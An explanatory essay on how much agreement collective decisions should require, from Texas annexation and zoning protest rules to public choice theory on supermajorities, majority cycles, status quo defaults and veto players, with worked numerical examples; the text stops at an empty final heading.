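Austin made 1,489 annexations between 1951 and late 2017, or about 22 a year, Community Impact reported. To measure the new rule's effect, we would need the same count for the years since, split into annexations requested by owners and those initiated by the city. The total alone could mislead, because owners who want city water may keep requesting annexation as often as before. Austin's principal planner expected owners' requests to replace the city's yearly list of areas to annex.

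### Who should pay for the city

The case for consent is strong when a city wants an area mainly for its taxes. Governor Greg Abbott, quoted in The Strong Firm's *A win for property owners*, called forced annexation "a form of taxation without representation". Ubell replies that residents can vote out council members who annex unwisely, but people outside the city cannot vote in its elections until after they are annexed, when their taxes have already gone up.

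Residents also can't be sure that annexation will bring better services. Austin annexed the Anderson Mill district in 2008 without a vote. The district's general manager told Community Impact that fire and ambulance services improved, but taxes rose and there were fewer police. He thought residents would have voted against joining. A consent rule would have required the city to offer them a better deal or not annex them. The rule might even have helped Austin, since one of its council members said that outlying areas cost more to serve than they bring in through taxes.

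The first argument against requiring consent is that it lets people use a city without paying for it. North Carolina's Supreme Court observed in 1981 that most people living just outside a city work and shop there and use its streets and parks. Annexation to Charlotte would have added 42 cents of tax per $100 of property value, or $840 a year on a $200,000 house. (Ubell prints the rate as ".42 cents", which must be a mistake.) A homeowner could easily vote against annexation to avoid that bill, even if the wider area would gain from shared roads and sewers.

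Ubell also argues that when cities cannot expand, they lose wealthier residents to the suburbs and keep poorer ones, many of them from minorities. Cities in Cumberland County, which the 1959 law exempted until 1983, could not annex the suburbs growing around them. By 1972 those suburbs had about 60,000 septic tanks, which the Fayetteville city manager called an environmental time bomb. One county is weak evidence about consent rules in general, but pollution from a septic tank can reach people who had no say in whether the area got sewers.

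Who votes can matter as much as how many votes are needed. Suppose a city has 9,000 voters, 60 percent of whom want to annex an area with 1,000 voters, where only 20 percent agree. In a combined vote, annexation wins with 5,600 votes out of 10,000. If the area votes separately, annexation loses there by 800 to 200. Arkansas and Iowa use combined votes, while Tennessee requires a majority in the area itself. A combined vote gives everyone a say, but it offers little protection to a small area next to a large city.

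Refusing annexation usually, but not always, leaves the boundary where it was. Near some military bases, the Texas Legislature gave voters a choice between annexation and city control over land use, so those voters cannot keep the existing rules.

### Holdouts in land assembly

A holdout is someone who would gain from a change but refuses consent to get a better deal. Suppose a developer needs five adjoining lots for a block of flats. Each lot is worth $200,000 to its owner, and the combined site is worth $1.5 million, so combining the lots creates a gain of $500,000 to share. The developer buys four lots for $250,000 each, or $1 million in total.

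Suppose a developer needs five lots and has bought four of them for $1 million. If the fifth owner refuses to sell, the developer can resell the four for only $800,000. The complete site would be worth $1.5 million, so the developer would pay up to $700,000 for the last lot. At that price, the five lots cost $1.7 million and the developer loses $200,000. A developer who expects this will not buy the first lot, and all five owners miss a profitable sale.

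Contracts that take effect only if all five owners sell would remove the risk of paying for four useless lots. But each owner would still have a veto, and the deal would fail if they all asked for more than $300,000.

Now suppose the fifth owner has lived in her house for forty years and would not willingly leave for less than $800,000. The five lots are then worth $1.6 million to their present owners, which is more than the developer can make from them, so the sale should not happen. She looks just like a holdout to the developer. A rule that let the other four owners force her to sell for $250,000 would prevent holdouts, but it would cost her $550,000.

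The same uncertainty arises when neighbours protest a rezoning. They may expect real harm from traffic or a tall building, or they may be using the petition to win concessions worth more than the harm. The risk of such bargaining is greatest when one owner can trigger the higher threshold alone, as in Plano. Annexation rules can limit this risk by offering another route to approval. In Alabama, a petition for annexation needs every owner's signature, but a majority of resident voters can approve annexation in an election, so a single owner cannot stop it.

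### People without a vote

The Texas protest rule counts only landowners, so a landlord in another city can sign a petition but a tenant who lives next to the site cannot. A petition can only raise the number of votes a project needs, and neighbours who want the project have no way to lower that number.

Tenants have more say over annexation in Texas, because those who are registered to vote can sign the petition or vote in the election. The Supreme Court ruled in 1907 that the US Constitution gives nobody a right to vote on annexation. But if a state holds a general vote, it may be barred from giving landowners a separate veto. Ubell notes that a federal appeals court struck down such a rule in 1978 because it let one class of voters cancel the decision of the rest. People already living in the city may also have no direct say, even though annexation could raise or lower their taxes.

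Would-be residents are the hardest group to include, because nobody knows who will live in a building before it is built. Some families who might have moved into Vista Park already lived in San Antonio and could vote for its council. Those living elsewhere in Texas could vote only for the state legislature, which later limited the petition.

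## Choosing how much agreement to require

Annexation rules range from requiring a simple majority to requiring every landowner's signature. A higher threshold stops some harmful changes but also blocks some useful ones, so whoever sets it has to decide how many useful changes to give up to prevent harmful ones.

### The two costs of a threshold

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask which threshold a person would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. The chapter is part of *The Calculus of Consent*, a founding work of public choice, which applies economics to politics. Buchanan and Tullock compare two costs the person expects to bear.

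External costs are the harm a person suffers from group decisions that go against her interests. If any resident could order repairs to her own street and bill all taxpayers, the town would spend far too much on streets, because each resident would get most of the benefit and pay little of the cost. Fewer such decisions get through when more people have to agree. Unanimity eliminates external costs, because each person can refuse anything that would harm her.

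Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains that the group never strikes. These costs rise steeply near unanimity. At a low threshold, if one member asks too much for her vote, the others can seek someone else's. Near unanimity they have no one to replace her, so every member can hold out for more, as the last landowner can when a developer needs every plot.

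The best threshold is the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose a member of a nine-person council expects the following costs each year.

| Votes needed | Harm from unwanted decisions | Cost of reaching decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $500 | $100 | $600 |
| 6 | $350 | $150 | $500 |
| 7 | $230 | $230 | $460 |
| 8 | $120 | $400 | $520 |
| 9 | $0 | $900 | $900 |

She would choose seven votes. If unwanted decisions did twice as much harm, the total would be $690 with seven votes and $640 with eight, so she would choose eight.

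Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect people to want different thresholds for different subjects. People might accept a modest threshold for schools or fire protection, but want near-unanimity for decisions that take away or redefine property. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of the zoning protest rule, which they describe as requiring near-consensus among neighbours, although in Texas a protest only raised the number of council votes needed.

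They see nothing special about simple majority, since 51 percent is hardly better than 49. But if fewer than half the votes are enough, two groups on the same council could pass contradictory decisions. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, notes that a threshold below half does no harm when the decisions cannot conflict. Four of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court are enough to take up a case, because hearing one case does not stop the court from hearing another. Where decisions can conflict, simple majority does stand out, because it is the lowest threshold that prevents contradictions.

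The method works best if the total cost has a single lowest point somewhere in the middle, but Nguyen (2024) shows in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* that it may not. The expected harm may stay high until almost everyone has to agree, as Buchanan and Tullock themselves expect for property. Persuading people may also get easier as more of their neighbours agree. If both are true, the lowest-cost choice can be at one extreme, either unanimity or no collective decision. The two costs could even offset each other exactly, which would make every threshold equally good.

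Even without these complications, the council member would have to put figures on future harms and bargains. Rae also doubted that the two costs belong on a single scale.

### Five voters and two ways to lose

Rae set bargaining costs aside and counted how often a voter would lose. A voter loses when the group blocks a change she wants or passes one she opposes.

Suppose there are five voters, each equally likely to favour or oppose a change, whatever the others think. For any one of them, the other four can vote in 16 equally likely ways. Of these, 1 has no votes in favour, 4 have one, 6 have two, 4 have three and 1 has four.

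With three votes required, a voter who wants the change loses if at most one of the others agrees with her, which happens in 5 cases out of 16. A voter who opposes it loses if at least three of the others want it, which also happens in 5 cases out of 16. She is equally likely to be on either side, so her chance of losing is 5/32 + 5/32 = 10/32. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Votes needed | Wanted change blocked | Unwanted change passed | Chance of losing |
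|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5/32 | 5/32 | 10/32 |
| 4 | 11/32 | 1/32 | 12/32 |
| 5 | 15/32 | 0 | 15/32 |

Lower thresholds are no better, because a voter loses 12/32 of the time when two votes are required and 15/32 of the time when one is. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority gives the lowest chance of losing.

Suppose an unwanted change harms a voter k times as much as the blocking of a change she wanted. Her expected harm, in thirty-seconds of the harm from one blocked change, is 5 + 5k with three votes required, 11 + k with four, and 15 with five. Requiring four votes is better for her than requiring three if 11 + k is less than 5 + 5k, which is true when k is greater than 1.5. Requiring five is better than requiring four if 15 is less than 11 + k, which is true when k is greater than 4.

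A quicker way to find these numbers is to compare each threshold with the next. Raising the threshold from three votes to four makes a difference only when exactly three voters favour the change. Blocking it means those three lose a total of 3, while the two who opposed it avoid a total loss of 2k, so the higher threshold is better if 2k is more than 3. When exactly four voters favour the change, requiring a fifth vote means those four lose a total of 4, while the remaining voter avoids a loss of k.

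In general, if a group considers imposing an unwanted change k times as bad as blocking a wanted one, a change should pass when it has more than k supporters for every opponent. A two-thirds rule therefore suits a group that sets k at two, and a three-quarters rule suits one that sets it at three. Rae suggests that a conservative would give unwanted change the greater weight. Others might do the same for an irreversible change, such as demolishing a historic building, but not for a flood barrier that a town needs before winter.

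### What the independence assumption hides

The quicker calculation does not depend on why voters agree, so its ranking of thresholds for the average voter holds even if their opinions are linked. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes a general version of the theorem that works for any known pattern of preferences. However, an average can hide which voters lose.

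Suppose three of the five voters always vote together, as do the other two, and the two blocs disagree half the time. With three votes required, the larger bloc never loses and the smaller one loses half of all votes. With four required, each bloc loses a quarter of the time, when it wants a change that the other rejects. A voter's average chance of losing rises from 20 to 25 percent, but the smaller bloc's chance falls by half. Someone who expects to belong to that bloc has good reason to prefer the higher threshold.

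Voters also have an incentive to form blocs. Rae calculates that each of five independent voters gets her way 11/16 of the time under simple majority. If three of them settle every question by majority vote among themselves and then vote together, each of the three gets her way 12/16 of the time. The two outsiders no longer affect the result, so each gets her way only 8/16 of the time.

Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge a similar limit. Their method assumes that people cannot predict whether they will be in the majority, and they say it has little relevance to a society with sharp class, racial or religious divisions in which one group already has a clear advantage.

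Both approaches also fail to account fully for intensity, or how much a decision matters to each person. Rae's count gives a mild annoyance the same weight as the loss of a home, and he set the problem aside as intractable. A single value of k cannot fully solve it, because some opponents of a change may lose far more than others.

A supermajority rule can even leave every member on the losing side most of the time. Suppose a council of nine requires six votes to pass a proposal, and each proposal gets exactly five, with support rotating evenly among the members. Every proposal fails, and each member is on the losing side of five in every nine decisions. Nakada and colleagues prove that only simple majority and weighted majority rules, in which some votes count for more, can guarantee that at least one member wins more than half the time, and only if ties are impossible.

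### Stopping majorities from going in circles

One argument for a higher threshold is that simple majorities may never settle on anything. Suppose the council must choose between plans A, B and C for a piece of land. Three members rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Six members prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. The result is a majority cycle, in which six members want to replace whichever plan is in force.

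Requiring seven votes would stop the cycle, but requiring six would not. Nobody can consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so each member supports at most two of the three replacements. The nine members can therefore cast at most 18 votes in favor, but three replacements at seven votes each would need 21. By the same reasoning, when there are m options, a threshold above (m − 1)/m of the voters rules out cycles.

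This count of options does not work for budgets and tax rates, which can take any value. As Pongou and Tondji report, Greenberg proved in 1979 that such choices always have at least one stable policy, and so a core, if the threshold is above D/(D + 1), where D is the number of dimensions, such as roads and schools in a budget. The proof assumes, roughly, that a voter who likes two policies also likes compromises between them.

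The majority this condition requires can be large, and it depends heavily on how the analyst counts the dimensions of a vote. Pongou and Tondji count four in Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union (immigration, trade, national security and living standards), which gives a threshold of 80 percent. They add that a simple majority was enough if the vote was a choice between two options.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), extending their 1988 result, found a much lower threshold by assuming more about voters. Under their assumptions, no alternative can beat the average voter's preferred policy if a change needs 64 percent of the votes, however many dimensions there are.

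Suppose policy has two dimensions, voters' preferred policies fill a triangle evenly, each voter prefers policies closer to her own, and the current policy is at the average position. A line through that point, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with sides two thirds as long, and so 4/9 of the area, leaving 5/9 of voters on the other side. A small move towards them can win almost 5/9 of the votes, or 55.6 percent, and no other move does better. In D dimensions, the corresponding limit is 1 − [D/(D + 1)]^D.

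| Dimensions | Threshold under Greenberg's condition | Threshold under Caplin and Nalebuff's 1988 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 | 66.7 percent | 55.6 percent |
| 3 | 75 percent | 57.8 percent |
| 4 | 80 percent | 59.0 percent |
| Very many | Close to 100 percent | Close to 63.2 percent |

The lower figures require the density of voters to be concave, which rules out separate clusters with few people between them. If a third of the voters sit at each corner of an equilateral triangle, the average voter's policy is at the centre. The two thirds at any two corners prefer the point halfway between them, so the centre loses under a 64 percent rule. The theorem may therefore offer no protection in a polarised country, or in a small committee, whose few members cannot form a smooth distribution.

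Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the average voter's policy will stay in force once adopted. The group may never adopt it, because a 64 percent rule can also protect other policies nearby.

A different procedure can make policy stable without a higher threshold. In Pongou and Tondji's model, opponents may amend a proposal, and its sponsors can withdraw it if they foresee a bad outcome. Suppose plan A is in force and the six members who prefer C propose it. The three who rank A first can offer B instead, which six members prefer to C. Three of C's sponsors like B less than A, so they would have been better off not proposing C. If they foresee this, A stays in force. Pongou and Tondji prove that simple majority always produces a stable policy under this procedure if voters are never indifferent between options.

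However, the same reasoning would have protected B or C if either had been in force. The procedure ends the cycle by preserving whichever plan came first, just as the seven-vote rule does.

*On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1998) compares voting rules by the range of preferences for which they avoid cycles. Simple majority has the widest range among rules that treat all voters equally, treat all options equally, and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. If a rule may favour one option, but its ranking of two options must not depend on a third, unanimity has the widest range. The choice between simple majority and unanimity therefore depends partly on whether it is acceptable to favour one option.

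### Making promises credible

People often need to know that a rule will last before they act on it. Suppose a company is considering a $10 million factory in a town that has promised low taxes. It will bring in $14 million if the promise holds, but only $6 million if the council repeals it. On average, the company profits only if the chance of repeal is below one half. If each new majority tends to reverse the last one's decisions, a two-thirds requirement for repeal may make the promise believable, and both the company and the town could gain.

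*Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (Munger and Vanberg, 2021) cites Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan's view that people use rules to predict what others will do, so every change destroys information. It also cites a 1992 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, which upheld the constitutional right to abortion partly because a generation had planned their lives around it. Because a simple majority of the court could end that right, it lasted only until the court's membership changed, and five of the nine justices ended it in 2022.

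A high threshold is a weak commitment if a simple majority can lower it. Nakada and colleagues describe work by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson on "self-stable" voting rules. A rule is self-stable if no alternative can win enough votes under that rule to replace it, and some groups have no such rule.

Making promises harder to break also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the factory pollutes a river, the company's allies need just over a third of the council to keep its tax advantage. If a simple majority can grant the advantage but only two thirds can repeal it, whoever holds power first can bind later councils. Similarly, Texas councils can now rezone land for flats more easily than they can reverse the decision.

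Schwartzberg accepts that constitutions need some stability but argues that they can get it without supermajority rules. She would have citizens and legislators deliberate for longer and then decide by majority. That would prevent hasty reversals, but a company planning thirty years ahead might still worry that a majority willing to wait could reverse a policy.

### Whether a high threshold is fair

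Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity protects everyone from harm holds only for new collective decisions. They mention a factory chimney that covers a neighbour's washing in soot. They count the soot as a cost of private activity, but if closing the chimney requires everyone's consent, the owner can refuse, and the neighbour has to live with smoke she never agreed to.

Rae (1975) concludes that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. If people disagree about whether to close a chimney, someone must accept an outcome against their will whether it is closed or stays in use.

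McGann argues that simple majority protects minorities better than a higher threshold. Suppose eight voters form two groups of three and one group of two. If a change needs five votes, any two groups can pass it together, so all three have the same bargaining power. If it needs six, it passes whenever both larger groups support it and fails otherwise, so the smallest group loses all its influence. If it needs seven, every group has a veto, but a veto is valuable only to a group that can accept the existing policy.

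McGann considers the worst policy that a voter could be unable to overturn, even by joining with others. Raising the threshold may add to the policies that a voter cannot overturn but never removes any, so the worst case can only stay the same or get worse. A person who knows nothing about her future position, and wants to avoid the worst outcome, should therefore choose simple majority.

This argument assumes that alliances shift. A minority facing a permanent majority gains nothing from the chance to form a new coalition. It also matters whether a later vote can repair the damage. A new majority can restore a benefit that the old one cut, but it cannot rebuild a community that has scattered after a demolition.

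Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules give citizens' judgments unequal weight. A two-thirds rule, for example, counts one opponent as heavily as two supporters. She thinks a democracy should presume that its citizens' judgments are equally good. She makes exceptions for juries and for a limited set of civil and political rights, but considers a voting threshold too blunt to protect only the minorities who need it.

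One of her cases is the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have added a guarantee of equal rights for women to the US Constitution. It failed in 1982 after 35 states had ratified it, three fewer than it needed. Seven more votes, spread across the senates of Nevada, North Carolina and Florida, would have been enough.

She also considers any particular threshold arbitrary, since someone who wants 60 percent cannot easily explain why it should not be 70. Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, reply that the right requirement can depend on the context without being arbitrary. The calculation with k partly supports them. A 60 percent threshold implies that an unwanted change is 1.5 times as bad as a blocked one, and a 70 percent threshold implies that it is about 2.3 times as bad. People can debate which ratio is closer to the truth for a given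 decision, though they are unlikely to settle the threshold to the nearest percentage point.

For binding referendums on constitutional questions, Qvortrup and Trueblood favour a minimum turnout, and further requirements where the context warrants them. They think critics exaggerate the burden. In Switzerland's 413 referendums between 1866 and 2015, voters or cantons rejected 228 proposals. Only nine of those failed because they won a majority of voters but not of cantons. Like the filibuster figures, this count leaves out proposals that politicians never made.

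A turnout requirement can also give opponents of a change a reason to stay home. Suppose the requirement is 50 percent, and 45 percent of the electorate supports the change while 15 percent opposes it. If everyone in both groups votes, turnout is 60 percent and the change passes. If the opponents stay home, turnout is 45 percent and the change fails.

### Buchanan's defenders and the case against coercion

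Munger and Vanberg answer the charge that Buchanan's approach privileges the status quo. They think critics confuse the complaint that the rule treats options unequally, which May's theorem makes precise, with the complaint that it treats people unequally. A rule that always favours existing law need not favour the same people every time, since someone may like the current tax code and dislike the zoning map. But people who do well under most existing laws will benefit from such a rule more often than others.

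Their main reply is that critics need a way to judge whether an arrangement is legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any test exists other than people's agreement. An economist may believe that a reform would benefit everyone if the winners compensated the losers, but Buchanan thought the only way to find out was to offer the compensation and see whether everyone accepted. He wanted unanimity mainly for choosing basic rules, and people could unanimously agree to make everyday decisions by majority.

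This is a good reply to someone who claims to know what is best for others, but a weaker defence of arrangements that the losers never accepted. If agreement is the only test of legitimacy, a government's seizure of land a century ago fails it too, yet under a unanimity rule nobody can return the land without the present owner's consent. Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan, in which unanimous agreement is sufficient but not necessary to make a change legitimate. That reading avoids the problem but gives up much of the case for requiring unanimity.

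Agreement can be a poor guide even when people reach it. Munger and Vanberg quote the political scientist Barry Weingast, who notes that some groups accept rules biased against them because refusing would ruin the chance of having a democracy at all. Nakada and colleagues describe what economists call spurious unanimity, where people agree only because at least one side is mistaken. For example, supporters and opponents of an amendment may both welcome a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view.

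The philosopher Gerald Gaus defends supermajorities on the ground that coercion always needs a justification. Ganghof (2012) explains in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy* that Gaus considers a law justified only if every reasonable citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no law on the subject. Legislators can err by passing a law that fails this test or by failing to pass one that meets it. Gaus thinks that passing an unjustified law is the worse mistake, and concludes that laws should be harder to pass than to block.

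Ganghof accepts Gaus's premises but rejects this conclusion. If everyone agrees on which laws pass the test, there are no unjustified laws to guard against. If legislators disagree, some will wrongly push for a law and others will wrongly resist one. Gaus holds that any departure from political equality needs a conclusive justification, and Ganghof argues that reasonable people can dispute whether a bias against legislation meets that standard. The effort of passing laws and people's attachment to the familiar already favour the status quo, so a further bias may be unnecessary.

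An ordinary supermajority rule also fits poorly with Gaus's principle, because it protects whatever law exists, while the principle supports a bias towards having no law. If a country has banned a drug, a two-thirds requirement for all legislation helps to keep the ban in force, although the ban is coercive. Gaus's argument fits better with a rule that makes coercive laws hard to pass and easy to repeal.

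### A simulated parliament under a two-thirds rule

The effect of a given threshold also depends on who sits in the chamber. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo, 2026) explores this with a computer model of a parliament whose 1,000 members belong to a larger party, a smaller party or a group of independents chosen by lot. The model is not evidence about real parliaments. Its members cannot trade votes, amend bills or compensate opponents, although a high threshold would give them a strong reason to do so.

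In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a law. Party members always support their own party's proposals and judge all others by a common party standard. Independents vote for a proposal only if its benefits to themselves and to society both meet their own standards. On average, a quarter of independents support a proposal.

Suppose the larger party has 55 percent of the seats that belong to parties. If there are no independents, it can pass laws alone under simple majority, but under a two-thirds rule it needs the smaller party, which therefore has a veto. Once there are more than about 332 independents, the two parties together fall short of two thirds. Beyond about 443, the two parties plus a quarter of the independents also fall short, and almost nothing passes. Under simple majority, this happens only beyond about 665.

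Millar-Sáez and colleagues score each parliament by multiplying the percentage of proposals that pass by their average benefit to society. Under simple majority, the score is highest with a moderate number of independents, because the larger party needs their votes. Under the two-thirds rule, there is no such peak. The main reason for a high threshold is that passing a law can hurt its opponents more than blocking it hurts its supporters, and the score does not account for this difference.

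A two-thirds rule may protect nobody when one party dominates. By the model's formula, a party with 80 percent of the party seats can pass laws alone until there are about 165 independents. Until that point, the smaller party has no veto, even though it is much weaker than the party that could block laws in the evenly divided parliament.

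## Choosing what happens when agreement fails

In most of the examples so far, the old rule stays in force if a vote fails. A group can choose a different default, such as letting the law expire, and that choice can change the result as much as the threshold does. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* with a model of local public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount the law fixes in advance. The official knows the voters' preferences and wants to spend as much as possible.

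### How a bad default helps the proposer

Suppose the proposer wants a budget of 9, and the one veto player wants a budget as close to 4 as possible. If the default is 2, a budget of 6 is equally good for her, because both are two away from 4. Romer and Rosenthal assume that people who are indifferent vote yes, so the proposer asks for 6 and gets it. If the default is 0, she accepts anything up to 8. If the default is 4, she rejects every other budget. In general, when the default d is 4 or less, the most she will accept is 4 + (4 − d), or 8 − d.

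| Default | Budgets the veto player accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 9 |

The veto player must consent in every row, but the result ranges from 4 to 9. In the first two rows, the deal leaves her no better off than the default because the proposer takes the whole gain.

To compare this with changing the threshold, suppose nine voters want budgets of 1 to 9, with a default of 2 and the same proposer. If a budget needs five votes, the proposer must win over the voter who wants 5, who accepts up to 8. If it needs six, the proposer must also win over the voter who wants 4, who accepts up to 6. Keeping the five-vote rule but raising the default from 2 to 4 also lowers the result to 6, so in this example it has the same effect as requiring a sixth vote.

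Voters may therefore do better if officials can spend some money without asking them. When the decisive voter wants 4 and the default is 0, the budget is 8. If the law lets the school spend 3 without a vote, the default becomes 3 and the budget falls to 5. Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though its condition doesn't affect how large the new one should be.

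In Oregon, when voters rejected a school district's proposed budget, the default budget was based on the district's 1916 spending, plus 6 percent a year. Many districts started from zero, so their default remained zero. From 1987 to 1990, the state instead set the default at or above the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

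The model allows only one vote. If a school board can propose a smaller budget after a defeat, voters can reject the first offer and wait for the next, so a bad default gives the board less power than it does in the model.

### Spending that continues and spending that lapses

In the United States, spending on Medicare continues until Congress changes the law, while "discretionary" spending lapses unless Congress approves it again. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) compares the two in a model where two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to themselves. The parties spend more on the public good if that spending continues by default. Both can also expect to be better off if they are patient, power changes hands often and their views are not too far apart.

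The school budget model suggests why. If the public good loses its funding whenever the parties disagree, the party out of power will accept a poor deal to avoid that. If the funding continues, that party can refuse a poor deal without losing the funding. A party that expects to lose power soon will therefore want funding to continue by default, but one that expects to govern for decades has little use for that protection.

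Letting spending continue when no new budget is agreed protects the people who already receive the money, even if the need for it has passed. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen, Eraslan and Zápal (2016) find that a rule under which all spending continues, or all of it lapses, is usually inefficient when needs change. They suggest more flexible arrangements, including expiry dates and programmes whose funding depends on circumstances, such as unemployment benefits that rise automatically in a recession.

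When a law has an expiry date, the people who benefit from it need a new agreement to keep it. The tax cuts that Congress passed in 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2010, and Congress extended them for two years. In January 2013 it made most of them permanent but let the top rate of income tax go back up. Republicans controlled the House and could have blocked that increase if the lower rate had continued by default. Because the lower rate was expiring, they needed the Senate and President Obama to agree to keep it.

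Expiry dates can also strengthen incumbents. To end outdated programmes, a 1976 Senate bill would have made Congress review and reauthorise federal programmes at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could give agencies more power over their budgets. Few legislators would let defence spending fall to zero, so a defence department that writes its own proposal could use the expiry date to get more than they want to spend. Expiry dates most threaten incumbents whose programmes few others would miss.

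### A fallback that nobody likes

Legislators sometimes choose a default that every side dislikes, so that everyone has a reason to agree. In August 2011 Congress gave a committee of twelve members until November to find ways of reducing the deficit. If they failed, automatic cuts of about $1.2 trillion over ten years would fall equally on defence, which mattered most to Republicans, and on other programmes, which mattered most to Democrats. The committee did not reach an agreement, and the cuts began in March 2013. Both parties disliked the cuts, but apparently less than the concessions needed for a deal.

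A bad default enlarges the winset but doesn't determine which policy in it the parties will choose. If two veto players have ideal budgets of 4 and 9 and the default is 0, both prefer any budget between 0 and 8 to the default. They can still fail to agree if each holds out for her favorite budget in that range, which is 4 for one and 8 for the other. The side that can better endure the default has more bargaining power, and it may well be the side that was better off to begin with.

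### Delays, overrides and going ahead without everyone

A veto that only delays a change protects incumbents for a limited time. Until 1987, one third of Finland's parliament could delay a bill until after the next election. *Equilibrium Veto Players* (Ganghof and Eppner 2016) treats this as almost an absolute veto, because it gave parties much the same reason to seek a two-thirds coalition as an absolute veto would. A delay of several years can defeat an urgent measure, such as help for a bankrupt industry, but may do little harm to a school curriculum reform.

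In Japan, a two-thirds majority in the lower house can pass a bill that the upper house has rejected. The government used this power in January 2008 to resume refuelling foreign warships in the Indian Ocean. The upper house can therefore protect incumbents from a narrow majority in the lower house, but not from a two-thirds majority.

Some agreements can also take effect without the parties that refuse. Amending the European Union's treaties requires every member state's consent, and in December 2011 Britain rejected new budget rules. In March 2012, 25 of the 27 members signed a separate treaty, usually called the Fiscal Compact. It needed ratification by only 12 of the 17 countries that used the euro to come into force, and it would bind only the countries that ratified it. It took effect in January 2013.

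For a euro-area country with doubts, the default was now a treaty among the others instead of no treaty, and any country that stayed out would also lose access to new loans from the euro area's rescue fund. When Ireland held a referendum in May 2012, its voters could keep Ireland out but could not stop the treaty, and they approved it. This method removes a holdout's bargaining power only if the others can manage without her, so it would not help a developer who needs all five plots of land.

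### Compensating the people who lose

Compensation leaves the veto in place and gives its holder something in return for accepting the change. Sweden's Social Democrats were over-represented in the upper house and opposed abolishing it until they suffered electoral setbacks. They then accepted a single chamber as part of a deal that also changed how voters elected the lower house. Ganghof and Eppner report that the party expected the new electoral system to help it by keeping its opponents divided.

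Exempting incumbents from a new rule is a cheaper way to win their consent than paying them, but it can make later reform harder. In 1970 Congress exempted existing coal-fired power plants from the strict standards of the Clean Air Act. Levinson and Sachs (2015) argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that this casual decision created a powerful interest group, which later obstructed measures against pollution and climate change. A single payment might have cost more in 1970, but it would not have given the plants' owners a continuing privilege to defend.

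### When small changes are not enough

A higher threshold makes changes smaller as well as rarer. Gilbert's *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017) illustrates the effect over time. Suppose the tax rate is 1 percent, and three legislators who must all agree want 2, 10 and 20 percent. The first accepts only a rate below 3, so they settle on 2.5. Opinion then shifts, and they want 3, 11 and 21. The first now accepts any rate below 3.5, so they raise it to 3.4.

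The rate has changed twice and is still more than seven points below what the middle legislator wants. Majority rule would also have allowed two changes, to 10 and then to 11 percent, each matching what the middle legislator wanted at the time. The unanimity rule therefore makes the law less popular without making it more stable. Gilbert argues that this happens when opinion moves slowly in one direction. If the first legislator had suddenly come to want 10 percent too, all three could have agreed to move straight to that rate.

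If many provisions of a constitution fall behind in this way, Gilbert expects people eventually to replace the whole document. French politicians began trying to revise the constitution of the Fourth Republic in 1950, partly to strengthen the executive, but after four years had passed only modest amendments. In 1958, during a crisis over Algeria, General de Gaulle's government drafted a new constitution, and voters approved it in a single vote. A package makes larger changes possible because people can accept a provision they dislike in exchange for one they want. But the war in Algeria might have brought down the Fourth Republic even if its constitution had been easy to amend.

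More systematic evidence comes from American ballots with two conflicting proposals. In 24 of 37 cases, the proposal closer to existing law won more votes. If each case were a coin toss, a result at least this favourable to the theory would occur about one time in twenty. The result supports only one step of the argument, that milder changes attract more votes. Gilbert's example of repeated small changes is a tax exemption for disabled veterans in Texas, which took four constitutional amendments between 2007 and 2015. Legislators may have wanted to proceed in small steps anyway.

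In Gilbert's example, opinion moves away from a fixed law. Policy drift, like that of the American minimum wage, can open a similar gap even if opinion stays the same. A default that adjusts can prevent some of this drift. Oregon's 1987 default guaranteed a school at least the previous year's spending in dollars, so with inflation at 4 percent, a school whose budget kept failing could lose almost 4 percent of its purchasing power each year. A default that rose with prices would have prevented that loss.

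In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) dispute the idea that more veto players must make policy harder to adapt. In one of their models, politicians can make a policy almost impossible to change to protect it from their successors. A politician who is likely to hold a veto later has less need to do this, so adding veto players can leave policy more flexible. They also find no trade-off across countries between keeping policies steady and adapting them to events, and they consider Chile better than Argentina at both. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the comparison counts against the idea that stable policies must be rigid.

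### Ways around a blocked change

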